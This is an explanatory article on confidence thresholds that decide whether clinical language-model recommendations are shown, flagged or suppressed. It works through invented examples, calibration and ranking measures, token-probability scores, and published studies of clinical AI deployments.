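# Confidence Thresholds for Gating Language-Model Recommendations in Clinical Care

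## What a show, flag and suppress gate does

Large language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions in ordinary prose. Some are now built into electronic health records, where clinicians use them to summarise patients' histories, suggest diagnoses and propose treatments. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. A confidence gate is one response to this problem. It compares a numerical estimate of how likely a recommendation is to be correct with fixed cut-offs, and the result determines whether and how the clinician sees the recommendation.

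A three-tier gate either shows a recommendation normally, flags it with a warning or a request for review, or suppresses it, in which case the clinician works without it.

The main argument for an automatic rule is the volume of answers. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the health record of one academic medical centre. The logs held 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, and users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 1,196 of them (1.6%).

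### From the answer to the screen

Suppose a doctor asks a language model what to prescribe for a woman with an uncomplicated bladder infection. The model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a long drug name such as nitrofurantoin usually takes several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. The finished answer might be "nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days".

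Another program then computes a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It can calculate the score from the token probabilities, prompt the model to rate its own confidence, compare several answers to the same question, or have a second model assess the answer. These methods differ a good deal in quality, and the quality of the score limits how well the gate can work.

The gate itself has no medical knowledge. It holds two numbers, a show cut-off and a higher-risk suppress cut-off below it, and applies them mechanically:

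- a score at or above the show cut-off: show;
- a score below the show cut-off but not below the suppress cut-off: flag;
- a score below the suppress cut-off: suppress.

Simpler gates have a single cut-off. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, built one for models that choose among a fixed list of answers. The model spreads its probability over K options, and the score is

C(p) = 1 − H(p) / log K,

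where H(p) is the entropy of the spread, a measure of how evenly the probability is divided. The score is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when every option has the same amount. If C(p) reaches the threshold, the gate accepts the answer; otherwise it defers the case to a clinician. A three-tier gate splits the deferred cases in two, and keeps the advice visible in the less doubtful half.

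### A thousand invented recommendations

The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic of a gate. A language model has made 1,000 antibiotic recommendations, and a panel of specialists has judged each one correct or wrong. The gate uses a show cut-off of 0.85 and a suppress cut-off of 0.50.

| Score | Recommendations | Mean score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
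| 0.95 and above | 400 | 0.98 | 380 | 20 | 95% | Show |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 170 | 30 | 85% | Show |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 200 | 0.78 | 150 | 50 | 75% | Flag |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 120 | 0.60 | 66 | 54 | 55% | Flag |
| Below 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 24 | 56 | 30% | Suppress |

The model is right 790 times and wrong 210 times. The gate shows 600 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. It flags 320, 104 of them wrong, and suppresses 80, 24 of them correct.

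The gate's obvious failure is that it shows 50 wrong recommendations without a flag. Nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the 550 good unflagged ones, and a clinician who has learned that unflagged advice is usually sound has some reason to check it less.

The 24 correct recommendations that the gate withheld are also failures. A patient may get a worse antibiotic because the better suggestion never appeared, and nobody in the consulting room can notice the mistake. The hospital can find such mistakes only if it stores suppressed recommendations and has someone review a sample of them.

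Moving either cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Raising the show cut-off to 0.95 lets only 20 wrong recommendations through without a warning, but it adds warnings to another 200 recommendations, 170 of which are correct. Raising the suppress cut-off to 0.70 withholds 110 wrong recommendations instead of 56, but it also withholds 90 correct ones instead of 24. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

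Flagging is a compromise between the two. It withholds nothing and warns about 104 errors, but it also puts a warning on 216 correct recommendations. A clinician who checks every flag therefore finds an error about one time in three, which may not be worth the time.

Three tiers are useful only if the recommendations in them differ in quality. Here they do, with 92% of the shown recommendations correct, 68% of the flagged ones and 30% of the suppressed ones. The tiers in real systems don't always differ this much. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for finding rare diseases, a second model checks the leading diagnosis and returns a verdict of confirm, flag or refute. The leading diagnosis was correct in 51.4% of the confirmed cases, 15.5% of the flagged ones and 12.1% of the refuted ones. The last two rates are so close that the system in effect has two tiers, and the paper recommends treating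 both flag and refute as a signal to widen the investigation.

### How to measure a gate

Coverage is the share of all recommendations that the gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones. When a gate has three outcomes, "accepts" can reasonably be defined in two ways, and the choice changes both figures considerably. If it means "shows without a warning", the invented gate has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 50 in 600, or 8.3%. If it also includes flagged advice, coverage rises to 92% and selective risk to 154 in 920, or 16.7%. Without a gate, the error rate is 21%.

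Coverage and selective risk mean little separately, because a gate can reach a very low error rate by accepting almost nothing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives an example from a decision system tested on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Without a threshold, the system was right 34.8% of the time. At a threshold of 0.4, it accepted 23% of patient encounters and was right on 64% of them. At 0.8, it accepted 3% and was right on 93% of them, and at 0.95, it accepted fewer than 1% and was right on 98.6% of them.

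Coverage and selective risk depend on the gate's cut-off, whereas discrimination is how well the underlying score ranks correct recommendations above wrong ones, whatever the cut-off. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

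The invented set contains 790 × 210 = 165,900 such pairs. The correct recommendation is in a higher band in 119,596 of them, and both recommendations are in the same band in another 25,108. Counting each tie as half gives 132,150 out of 165,900, so the AUROC based on the bands alone is about 0.80. The score ranks fairly well, but 20 errors are still in the top band.

Scores are well calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored around 0.8 are correct. The invented model is overconfident in every band. Its mean score is 0.98 in the top band, where 95% of the answers are correct, and 0.40 in the bottom band, where 30% are correct.

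Scores can have one of these two properties without the other. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC would still be about 0.80, but no recommendation would reach 0.85 and the gate would not show any of them.

Hossain and colleagues saw something similar when they tested PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance examinations. With a cut-off of 0.7 and the raw scores, the gate accepted 54% of the answers, and 57% of the accepted answers were right. They then applied temperature scaling, which lowers overconfident scores without changing the answers. At the same cut-off, the gate accepted 22% of the answers, and 72% of those were right. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarizes how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, barely changed (0.376 before, 0.375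 after). Their full method, which also averages over repeated runs of the model with parts of it randomly switched off, cut coverage to 10% and raised accuracy on the accepted answers to 82%, but it did not improve the ranking either. The gate became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and raising the cut-off on the raw scores could have made it about as cautious.

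### Who decides on 0.85 and 0.50

The cut-offs in the worked example are illustrative, and no hospital should copy them. Does any published standard supply better ones?

The people who build gates choose the numbers locally. Hossain and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a protocol for deciding which diagnoses need a clinician's review. The hospital fixes three parameters before deployment according to its tolerance for risk. If neither of the protocol's two automatic tiers passes a local certification test, every case goes to a clinician.

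Unell and colleagues chose their cut-offs by tuning, and their results show how far apart two defensible cut-offs can be. Before the language model answers, their score estimates the chance that the user will reject the answer with a thumbs-down. This differs from estimating correctness, because a user may reject an accurate answer for its style or for leaving out a detail. A higher score means a rejection is more likely, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from the worked example. The score's AUROC was 0.719. The team tuned a series of cut-offs on earlier data, each for a different balance between false alarms and missed rejections, and tried them on 427 rated queries set aside for testing.

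At a threshold of 0.833, meant for withholding answers, the score picked out 25 queries. Users had rejected the answers to 22 of these and accepted the other 3. The score missed 146 other rejections at this threshold. At 0.102, meant for warnings, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also marked 248 answers that users had accepted.

Unell and colleagues treat these as two separate uses of one score. Combined in a three-tier gate, they would suppress 25 answers, flag 390 and show 12 without a warning. A warning on 91% of all answers does little to distinguish the bad ones from the good. This is mostly due to the score, which has an AUROC of 0.719, so a threshold that catches nearly every bad answer also marks nearly every good one.

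US regulation does not give hospitals a confidence threshold to adopt. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains which decision-support programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Its four statutory criteria concern the kind of data the software takes in, the kind of information it displays, whether it supports a professional's decision, and whether that professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. None of them sets a minimum confidence score. A specialty society or a health service may have issued figures of its own.

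A universal cut-off would settle very little unless it also specified the score, because the same number means different things on different scores. On the entropy score that Hossain and colleagues use, for example, a model that puts 85% of its probability on one of four options and 5% on each of the others gets a C(p) of about 0.58, so its answer would fail a cut-off of 0.7. A cut-off of 0.8 let through 3% of cases on the MIMIC-IV system, while 0.85 lets through 60% in the invented set.

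### Confidence and severity

A confidence gate sorts a model's recommendations by how likely they are to be right. Hospital software has long sorted its warnings into tiers too, but the tiers for drug-interaction alerts are usually based on severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the problem were real and nobody dealt with it.

Two recommendations can both score 0.90, and so have the same chance of error, but differ greatly in the harm an error would do. If one is wrong, the patient takes tablets for two days longer than necessary. If the other is wrong, a patient with a severe penicillin allergy gets penicillin. A gate that uses only the score shows both in the same way. A hospital cares about roughly the chance of error times the harm an error would do, so it might reasonably require a higher score before showing advice on dangerous drugs.

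Hossain and colleagues' gate decides on confidence alone. Afterwards, they weight each test question by severity, from 1.0 for routine facts to 3.0 for medication, diagnosis and treatment. They count as "harmful overconfident" any wrong answer that passed a confidence cut-off of 0.8 on a question weighted 2.5 or more. The weights measure severity only roughly, because they come from keyword rules (a drug name ending in "-statin", the word "sepsis") and not from clinicians' judgements of the individual questions. Separating severity from confidence is still useful because it shows how severe the questions with confident errors are, as well as how many such errors there are.

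AI Consult grades its alerts mainly by severity, although its colours closely resemble a confidence gate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and rings a small bell that the clinician may ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The model picks the colour by following definitions and examples in its instructions; missing vital signs, for instance, call for red. When early versions raised too many red alerts, the team rewrote the instructions, since there was no numerical cut-off to move. Korom and colleagues say that red marks a high probability or severity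 of harm, so likelihood plays a part, but the likelihood of harm to the patient differs from the likelihood that the model's advice is correct.

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the outputs behind AI Consult's red alerts. The panel judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The colour indicated how serious the apparent problem was, but because all 1,000 were red, it did not help clinicians pick out the 42. A good confidence score, if one were available, would help them do that.

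### Cedars-Sinai Connect

At least one clinic has used a gate that withholds advice in ordinary care. Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic for patients in California, is a joint venture between Cedars-Sinai and K Health, which developed its AI, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). A patient answers about 25 questions in an app in five minutes. The software combines the answers with the patient's health record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and gives the physician suggested prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. The physician then sees the patient by video.

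The software presents these recommendations only when its confidence is sufficient. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI as an ensemble of discriminative models, which sort cases into categories, with rules from clinical guidelines added. By that description, it is not a language model. Its gate uses the estimated probability that the patient needs referral to an emergency department. When that probability falls in an intermediate range, the software suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds everything else. Outside that range, the physician can see the full set of recommendations.

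So "low confidence" here means doubt about how urgent the case is. If a visit is clearly non-urgent, this gate would let the diagnosis through even if it is a guess. The withheld zone is also in the middle of the scale, whereas in the worked example it is at the bottom.

The study looked back at 1,023 visits that adults with acute symptoms made between 12 June and 14 July 2024. Of these, 733 concerned respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental complaints, for which earlier work had found the AI accurate. Zeltzer and colleagues dropped 94 visits with incomplete records, leaving 639. They then dropped 133 (21%) in which the AI had withheld its recommendations and 45 that a non-physician had handled, leaving 461.

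In 262 of the 461 visits, the physician's decisions agreed with the AI's on every point. Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random 85 of the others, with results weighted to represent the full 461. For each visit, at least two of them rated the AI's recommendations and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and potentially harmful in 2.8%. For the physicians' decisions, the figures were 67.1% and 4.6%. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician in 11.3%, and the two tied in the rest.

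There are good reasons to be cautious about these ratings. K Health funded the study and employed eight of its eleven authors. Its employees also extracted and analysed data and helped adjudicate, although academics at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a physician's critique of the study, Shahriar adds that 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third adjudicator, which is a lot for simple complaints. Physicians also had to scroll down to find the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did.

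The exclusion of the 133 visits matters more for judging the gate than any of this. Shahriar remarks that the AI declined to advise in one case out of five, even after the study had selected simple complaints with complete records. The physicians had to see those patients too. A reader replying to his essay wrote that any doctor's decisions would look stellar with the least certain 21% left out.

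The results from the 461 visits show how good the recommendations were after gating. They don't show how much the gate contributed, because that depends on the quality of the recommendations it hid, and the adjudicators did not score those from the 133 visits. If, hypothetically, 77% of the hidden recommendations were optimal, the gate hid about 103 optimal recommendations without improving the quality of those shown. If only 30% were optimal, it hid 40 optimal recommendations and 93 worse ones. The published results would be the same in both cases.

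In the invented antibiotic example, 766 of the 920 recommendations shown or flagged to the clinician are correct (83.3%), compared with 79% of all 1,000. Suppression therefore raises the accuracy of the visible advice by about four percentage points, but it also withholds 24 correct recommendations. Both numbers depend on the bottom row of the table, which a study restricted to visits above the threshold leaves out. A clinic could fill in that row by having the software write recommendations in the background for the withheld visits and having blinded reviewers score them. To find out whether withholding the advice improves care, a study would have to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the gate.

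## Taking a confidence score from token probabilities

The gate at Cedars-Sinai Connect uses the probability of an emergency referral, whereas a language model supplies only token probabilities. The model already computes these to generate text, so they are the easiest basis for a confidence score. They work fairly well for single-letter answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but there is much less reason to trust them for a sentence about a patient.

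### From logits to probabilities

At each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw number with no fixed range, and the softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1.

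Suppose a multiple-choice version of the bladder-infection question has four options, with nitrofurantoin as option A, and the model gives the letters A to D logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0.

| Option | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| B | 2 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

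At a temperature of 1, the exponentials add up to 159.5, so A's probability is 148.4 / 159.5, or 0.93. A temperature of 2 halves every logit before the exponential, which lowers A's probability to 0.69. With the cut-offs from the worked example (0.85 and 0.50), the gate shows the answer at a temperature of 1 and flags it at 2, although the model, the question and the answer are the same.

Developers normally use temperature to control how varied a model's writing is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. A gate's cut-off means little unless the temperature used to compute the score stays fixed. Temperature scaling deliberately adjusts the token probabilities by choosing the temperature that best fits the model's record of right and wrong answers.

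The table also assumes that the four letters share all the probability, whereas a real model spreads it over tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose A gets 0.60, the other three letters get 0.10 between them, and the remaining 0.30 goes to tokens such as "The". The raw score for A is 0.60, but dividing by the letters' total of 0.70 gives a normalised score of 0.86. Both scores are reasonable, but the gate flags the recommendation if it uses the raw score and shows it if it uses the normalised one.

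### From one token to a whole answer

The simplest token-based score is the answer-token probability, meaning the probability of the one token that states the answer. For option A it is 0.93. This score ignores how the rest of the probability falls among the other options, which entropy takes into account:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms, the entropy of the four options is 0.311 at a temperature of 1 and 0.928 at a temperature of 2, compared with 1.386 for four equally likely options. The formula that Hossain and colleagues use converts these values to confidence scores of 0.78 and 0.33. An entropy-based gate therefore flags option A at a temperature of 1 and suppresses it at a temperature of 2, so the same logits have now led to all three outcomes.

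Most clinical advice is longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and on the tokens already written. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of hundreds of fractions becomes too small to store accurately. The total is the sequence log-likelihood:

log p(y) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

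where x is the question and y_t is token number t of the answer.

This score falls with every extra token, so a gate that uses it mostly measures how short an answer is. If each token has a probability of 0.97, a 5-token answer has a joint probability of 0.86 and a 40-token answer has 0.30. The gate would show the short answer and suppress the long one, even though every token in both has the same probability. At 0.97 per token, an answer drops below the show cut-off at 6 tokens and below the suppress cut-off at 23.

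Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−log p(y) / n)

A lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. Both answers above have a perplexity of 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.97 for both answers.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a 40-token recommendation, for example, the token that determines the drug might have a probability of 0.40 and the other 39 a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.97, which would put the recommendation in the top band of the worked example. The joint probability is 0.27, low enough for the recommendation to be suppressed. Neither number is close to 0.40, the model's probability for the drug. Long drug names make this worse because, once the model has written the first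 piece of "nitrofurantoin", only one spelling fits. The remaining pieces are therefore close to certain, and they raise the average without adding evidence that the drug is right.

### Nine models on licensing questions

Length is not a problem when the answer is a single letter. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested how well token probability works for such answers in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. In 2024 they put 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination to nine models, three from OpenAI and six from Meta, Microsoft and Google whose weights anyone can download. They prompted each model to give the letter of the correct answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, in a fixed sentence with no further comment. Each answer had two scores, the model's stated confidence and the probability of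 the letter it chose.

Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 89% for GPT-4o. The table shows each model's AUROC for the two scores, the best cut-off for token probability, and the accuracy of answers above and below it.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Best token cut-off | Correct above it | Correct below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |
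| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | nearly 100% | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | nearly 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | nearly 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | nearly 100% | 85% | 47% |

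Token probability ranked the answers much better than stated confidence did in all nine models. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different extremes, with 0.71 as the lowest AUROC for token probability and 0.52 to 0.68 as the range for stated confidence.) The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80 and in multiples of five, which left few distinct values for separating good answers from bad. GPT-3.5 typically gave a rating of 100, and even the best cut-off for its ratings let through 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Results for stated confidence are more mixed with newer models and other ways of asking.

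GPT-4o's token probabilities would make a useful gate. At the best cut-off, 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones passed. It answered 89% of 2,522 questions correctly, so roughly 1,770 right answers and 36 wrong ones passed. A gate with this cut-off would have a coverage of about 72% and a selective risk of 2%, compared with an error rate of 11% without a gate.

Those figures slightly overstate the gate's performance, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to report the results. They chose the cut-off that maximized Youden's J, which is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. This measure doesn't account for how much each kind of mistake harms a patient.

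The best cut-offs are all above the worked example's show cut-off of 85%. Typical token probabilities ranged from 93% for Phi-3-Medium to almost 100% for GPT-4, so an 85% cut-off would probably let through more than half of every model's answers. For the stronger models, the useful differences are between values like 99% and 99.9%. If a hospital switched from Llama 3.1-8b to the larger version and kept the old cut-off of 91%, it would be well below the new model's best cut-off of 99%.

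### Good ranking, poor probabilities

All nine models were overconfident, the smaller ones more so. Bentegeac and colleagues measured this partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Brier scores ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b using token probability, and from 0.10 to 0.42 using stated confidence.

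Assigning a score of 0.5 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25. Gemma 2-9b's token probabilities did worse than that, although they ranked answers much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.74. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.09 is only slightly better than the 0.098 that would result from assigning 0.89 to every answer. So a clinician should not read a token probability of 0.97 as a 97% chance that the answer is right, even where a gate could use it to sort answers.

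The ranking held up under most of the changes the team tried. Telling the model that it was a medical expert made little difference. Adding three worked examples to the prompt helped two of the weaker models slightly (GPT-3.5 went from 0.70 to 0.74). Results were similar for questions on basic science and on clinical knowledge. Entropy did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter, so there is little reason to compute entropy for lettered questions.

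Perplexity did worse in every model; for Llama 3.1-70b, the AUROC was 0.77 rather than 0.84. Bentegeac and colleagues define perplexity as the product of one over each token's probability, without the usual averaging over length. They calculated it over the whole response, which contained a stock sentence and a confidence number as well as the letter, so I suspect that tokens irrelevant to the medical question made the score less informative.

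Language mattered more. On 3,413 licensing questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. The team suspects that these small models were trained on too little Chinese text. A gate built on either model would have separated correct from incorrect Chinese answers only slightly better than chance, and a hospital would have discovered this only by checking the answers.

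These results may not apply to current models. The developers have since replaced all nine models tested. Those models gave their answer letter immediately, whereas today's leading models usually write out a chain of reasoning first. Token probability ranked answers better in the more accurate of the nine, which would suggest it works better in newer models if greater accuracy were the only change.

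### Several wordings for one recommendation

Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to written answers, in which no single token contains the decision. Beyond the lack of a good formula for combining tokens, the more basic difficulty is that a token probability measures how likely a piece of wording is. Wording and meaning coincide on a lettered question because the examiner makes each letter stand for a distinct answer. In ordinary prose, a phrase can be ambiguous, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

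Suppose the model could answer the bladder-infection question in several ways. "Prescribe nitrofurantoin" has a probability of 0.40, "Nitrofurantoin is the best choice" 0.30, and "I would start nitrofurantoin" 0.20. The remaining 0.10 goes to sentences that name another drug. The three nitrofurantoin sentences have a combined probability of 0.90, which is high enough for the gate to show the recommendation. But the gate scores only the sentence the model writes, which has a probability of 0.40, so it suppresses the recommendation. To recover the 0.90, the system must identify which sentences mean the same thing, usually by generating several answers and grouping them by meaning.

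The opposite mistake, a high score for a wrong recommendation, is more dangerous. A model may give "100 mg twice daily" a very high probability because the phrase follows the drug's name in so many documents. The dose can still be wrong for the patient, whose kidneys may not clear the drug. If the patient's kidney function is missing from the record, the model's probabilities cannot reflect it.

### Next-word probability and the probability of disease

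If a language model answers "Yes" to "Does the patient have sepsis?", the token probability of "Yes" can also look like a pre-test probability, which is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result arrives. Doctors use the pre-test probability to decide whether a test is worthwhile and what a positive result would mean.

*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had established from the charts who had sepsis (43%), an arrhythmia (16%) or congestive heart failure (11%). The team turned each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments into sentences and gave them to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. The team then asked the models about each disease in turn, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered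 options, and applied softmax to the logits of the two letters.

The resulting scores had a mean AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance, and stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 for all patients and diseases. Asking the models for a percentage gave a similar AUROC of 0.509.

Expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency across bands of scores, can be misleading on its own. For sepsis, the token scores had an error of 0.07, while XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that the team trained on the raw data for comparison, had 0.09. The token scores looked better calibrated only because they stayed near 0.33, which is fairly close to the true share of 43%. For heart failure, where the true share is 11%, their error rose to 0.21 with one model and 0.25 with the other.

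The last layer of each language model did contain some information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues fed its values into XGBoost, the combination predicted sepsis nearly as well as XGBoost did from the raw data. But this required training on patients with known diagnoses, and using the probability of "Yes" involved no such training.

The probabilities of the answer letters may have done much worse here than on the licensing questions partly because the models were older and, in one case, small, and because long strings of laboratory values may be hard for them to use. The tasks also differ. An examiner writes a case so that the text points to one best answer, so doubt mostly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, whereas a deteriorating patient's chart may leave even an expert unsure. A good score would then have to match how often similar patients turn out to have sepsis, and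 learning to predict the next word of general text gives a model no direct practice at that. If clinical software printed the probability of the word "sepsis" beside the diagnosis, clinicians could mistake it for the patient's chance of having sepsis.

### What post-training does to the scores

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, typically through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Pre-training penalises a model whose probabilities don't match the text, but rewarding preferred answers does not.

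Studies usually find that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), relying on OpenAI's 2024 report, states that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier work similarly, and adds that some researchers found stated confidence better calibrated than token probability in instruction-tuned models. Bentegeac and colleagues mostly found token probability better calibrated, with some exceptions among the larger models, so which is better may depend on the model and the measure.

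*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities of the first token of the response over the course of RLHF, across many prompts. Entropy fell steadily as the model put more of its probability on a few tokens. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as describing a scene in a few words, so the result concerns the shape of the probabilities and not medical accuracy.

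*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) directly compares a base model with its assistant version, but it uses Llama 2, which is now very old. The base model was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, and averaging over paraphrases improved its calibration only a little. The paper presents this as evidence that post-training may tie a model's answers too closely to particular wordings.

Post-training need not have this effect. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. But a hospital that buys access to a commercial model cannot control how the developer trained it.

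A gate can still work with inflated scores if they keep their order, because its builders can move the cut-offs. GPT-4o still had an AUROC of 0.87 after post-training. The practical danger is that a model update changes the scores and nobody adjusts the cut-offs.

### What reasoning does to the final token

Step-by-step reasoning is a more serious problem, because it changes what the final token's probability measures. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty about a question before the model reasons, U(x), from the uncertainty that remains given a particular chain of reasoning, U(x, r). A clinician sees one answer reached by one chain, so the gate needs the probability that this answer is correct given the question and that chain.

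When a model reasons before choosing a lettered answer, the probability of that letter is a poor confidence score. Suppose that, over many attempts at the same question, the model's reasoning concludes in favor of nitrofurantoin 60% of the time and ciprofloxacin 40% of the time. Each chain of reasoning ends by naming the drug, so the matching letter then has a probability of perhaps 0.99. The gate receives 0.99 whichever drug the model chose, and this score doesn't reflect how much the choice varies between attempts.

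There is some evidence of this kind of inflation. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that confidence scores based on token log probabilities were above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and that their calibration got worse as the reasoning went on.

This result needs some care because the experimenters had no labels for the intermediate steps, so they compared the score at each step with the correctness of the final answer. They acknowledge this mismatch and attribute the narrow range of scores partly to the formulas used to compute them. Measuring scores at each reasoning step also doesn't test the probability of the final answer letter. Bentegeac and colleagues themselves expect reasoning models to make uncertainty harder to estimate. Repeating their study with current models, with reasoning on and then off, would help a great deal.

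### Which models return the numbers

Some developers now withhold token probabilities entirely. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) says that token likelihoods "are not directly accessible in deployment", so calibration must be measured through stated probabilities. The claim about access is too broad, but it is close to true for the leading commercial models.

Developers who provide token probabilities usually return them as logarithms, called log probabilities. A probability of 0.93 has a log probability of −0.07, and values closer to 0 mean the token is more likely.

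OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, which implies that neither returns log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it. A hospital using OpenAI's models therefore has to choose between the strongest reasoning and a token-based confidence score.

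Even with reasoning off, users of slightly older models had trouble getting log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when he asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got GPT-5.4 to return twenty. Calculating entropy requires these alternatives, though an answer-token probability requires only the chosen token. Another developer reported, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the log probabilities came back empty when he asked for output in a fixed format, which clinical software often needs to put the drug, dose and duration in the right fields.

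Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers try its model, Claude, with OpenAI's tools. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. The page does not cover Anthropic's main interface. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues left Claude out of their study because it gave no access to log probabilities.

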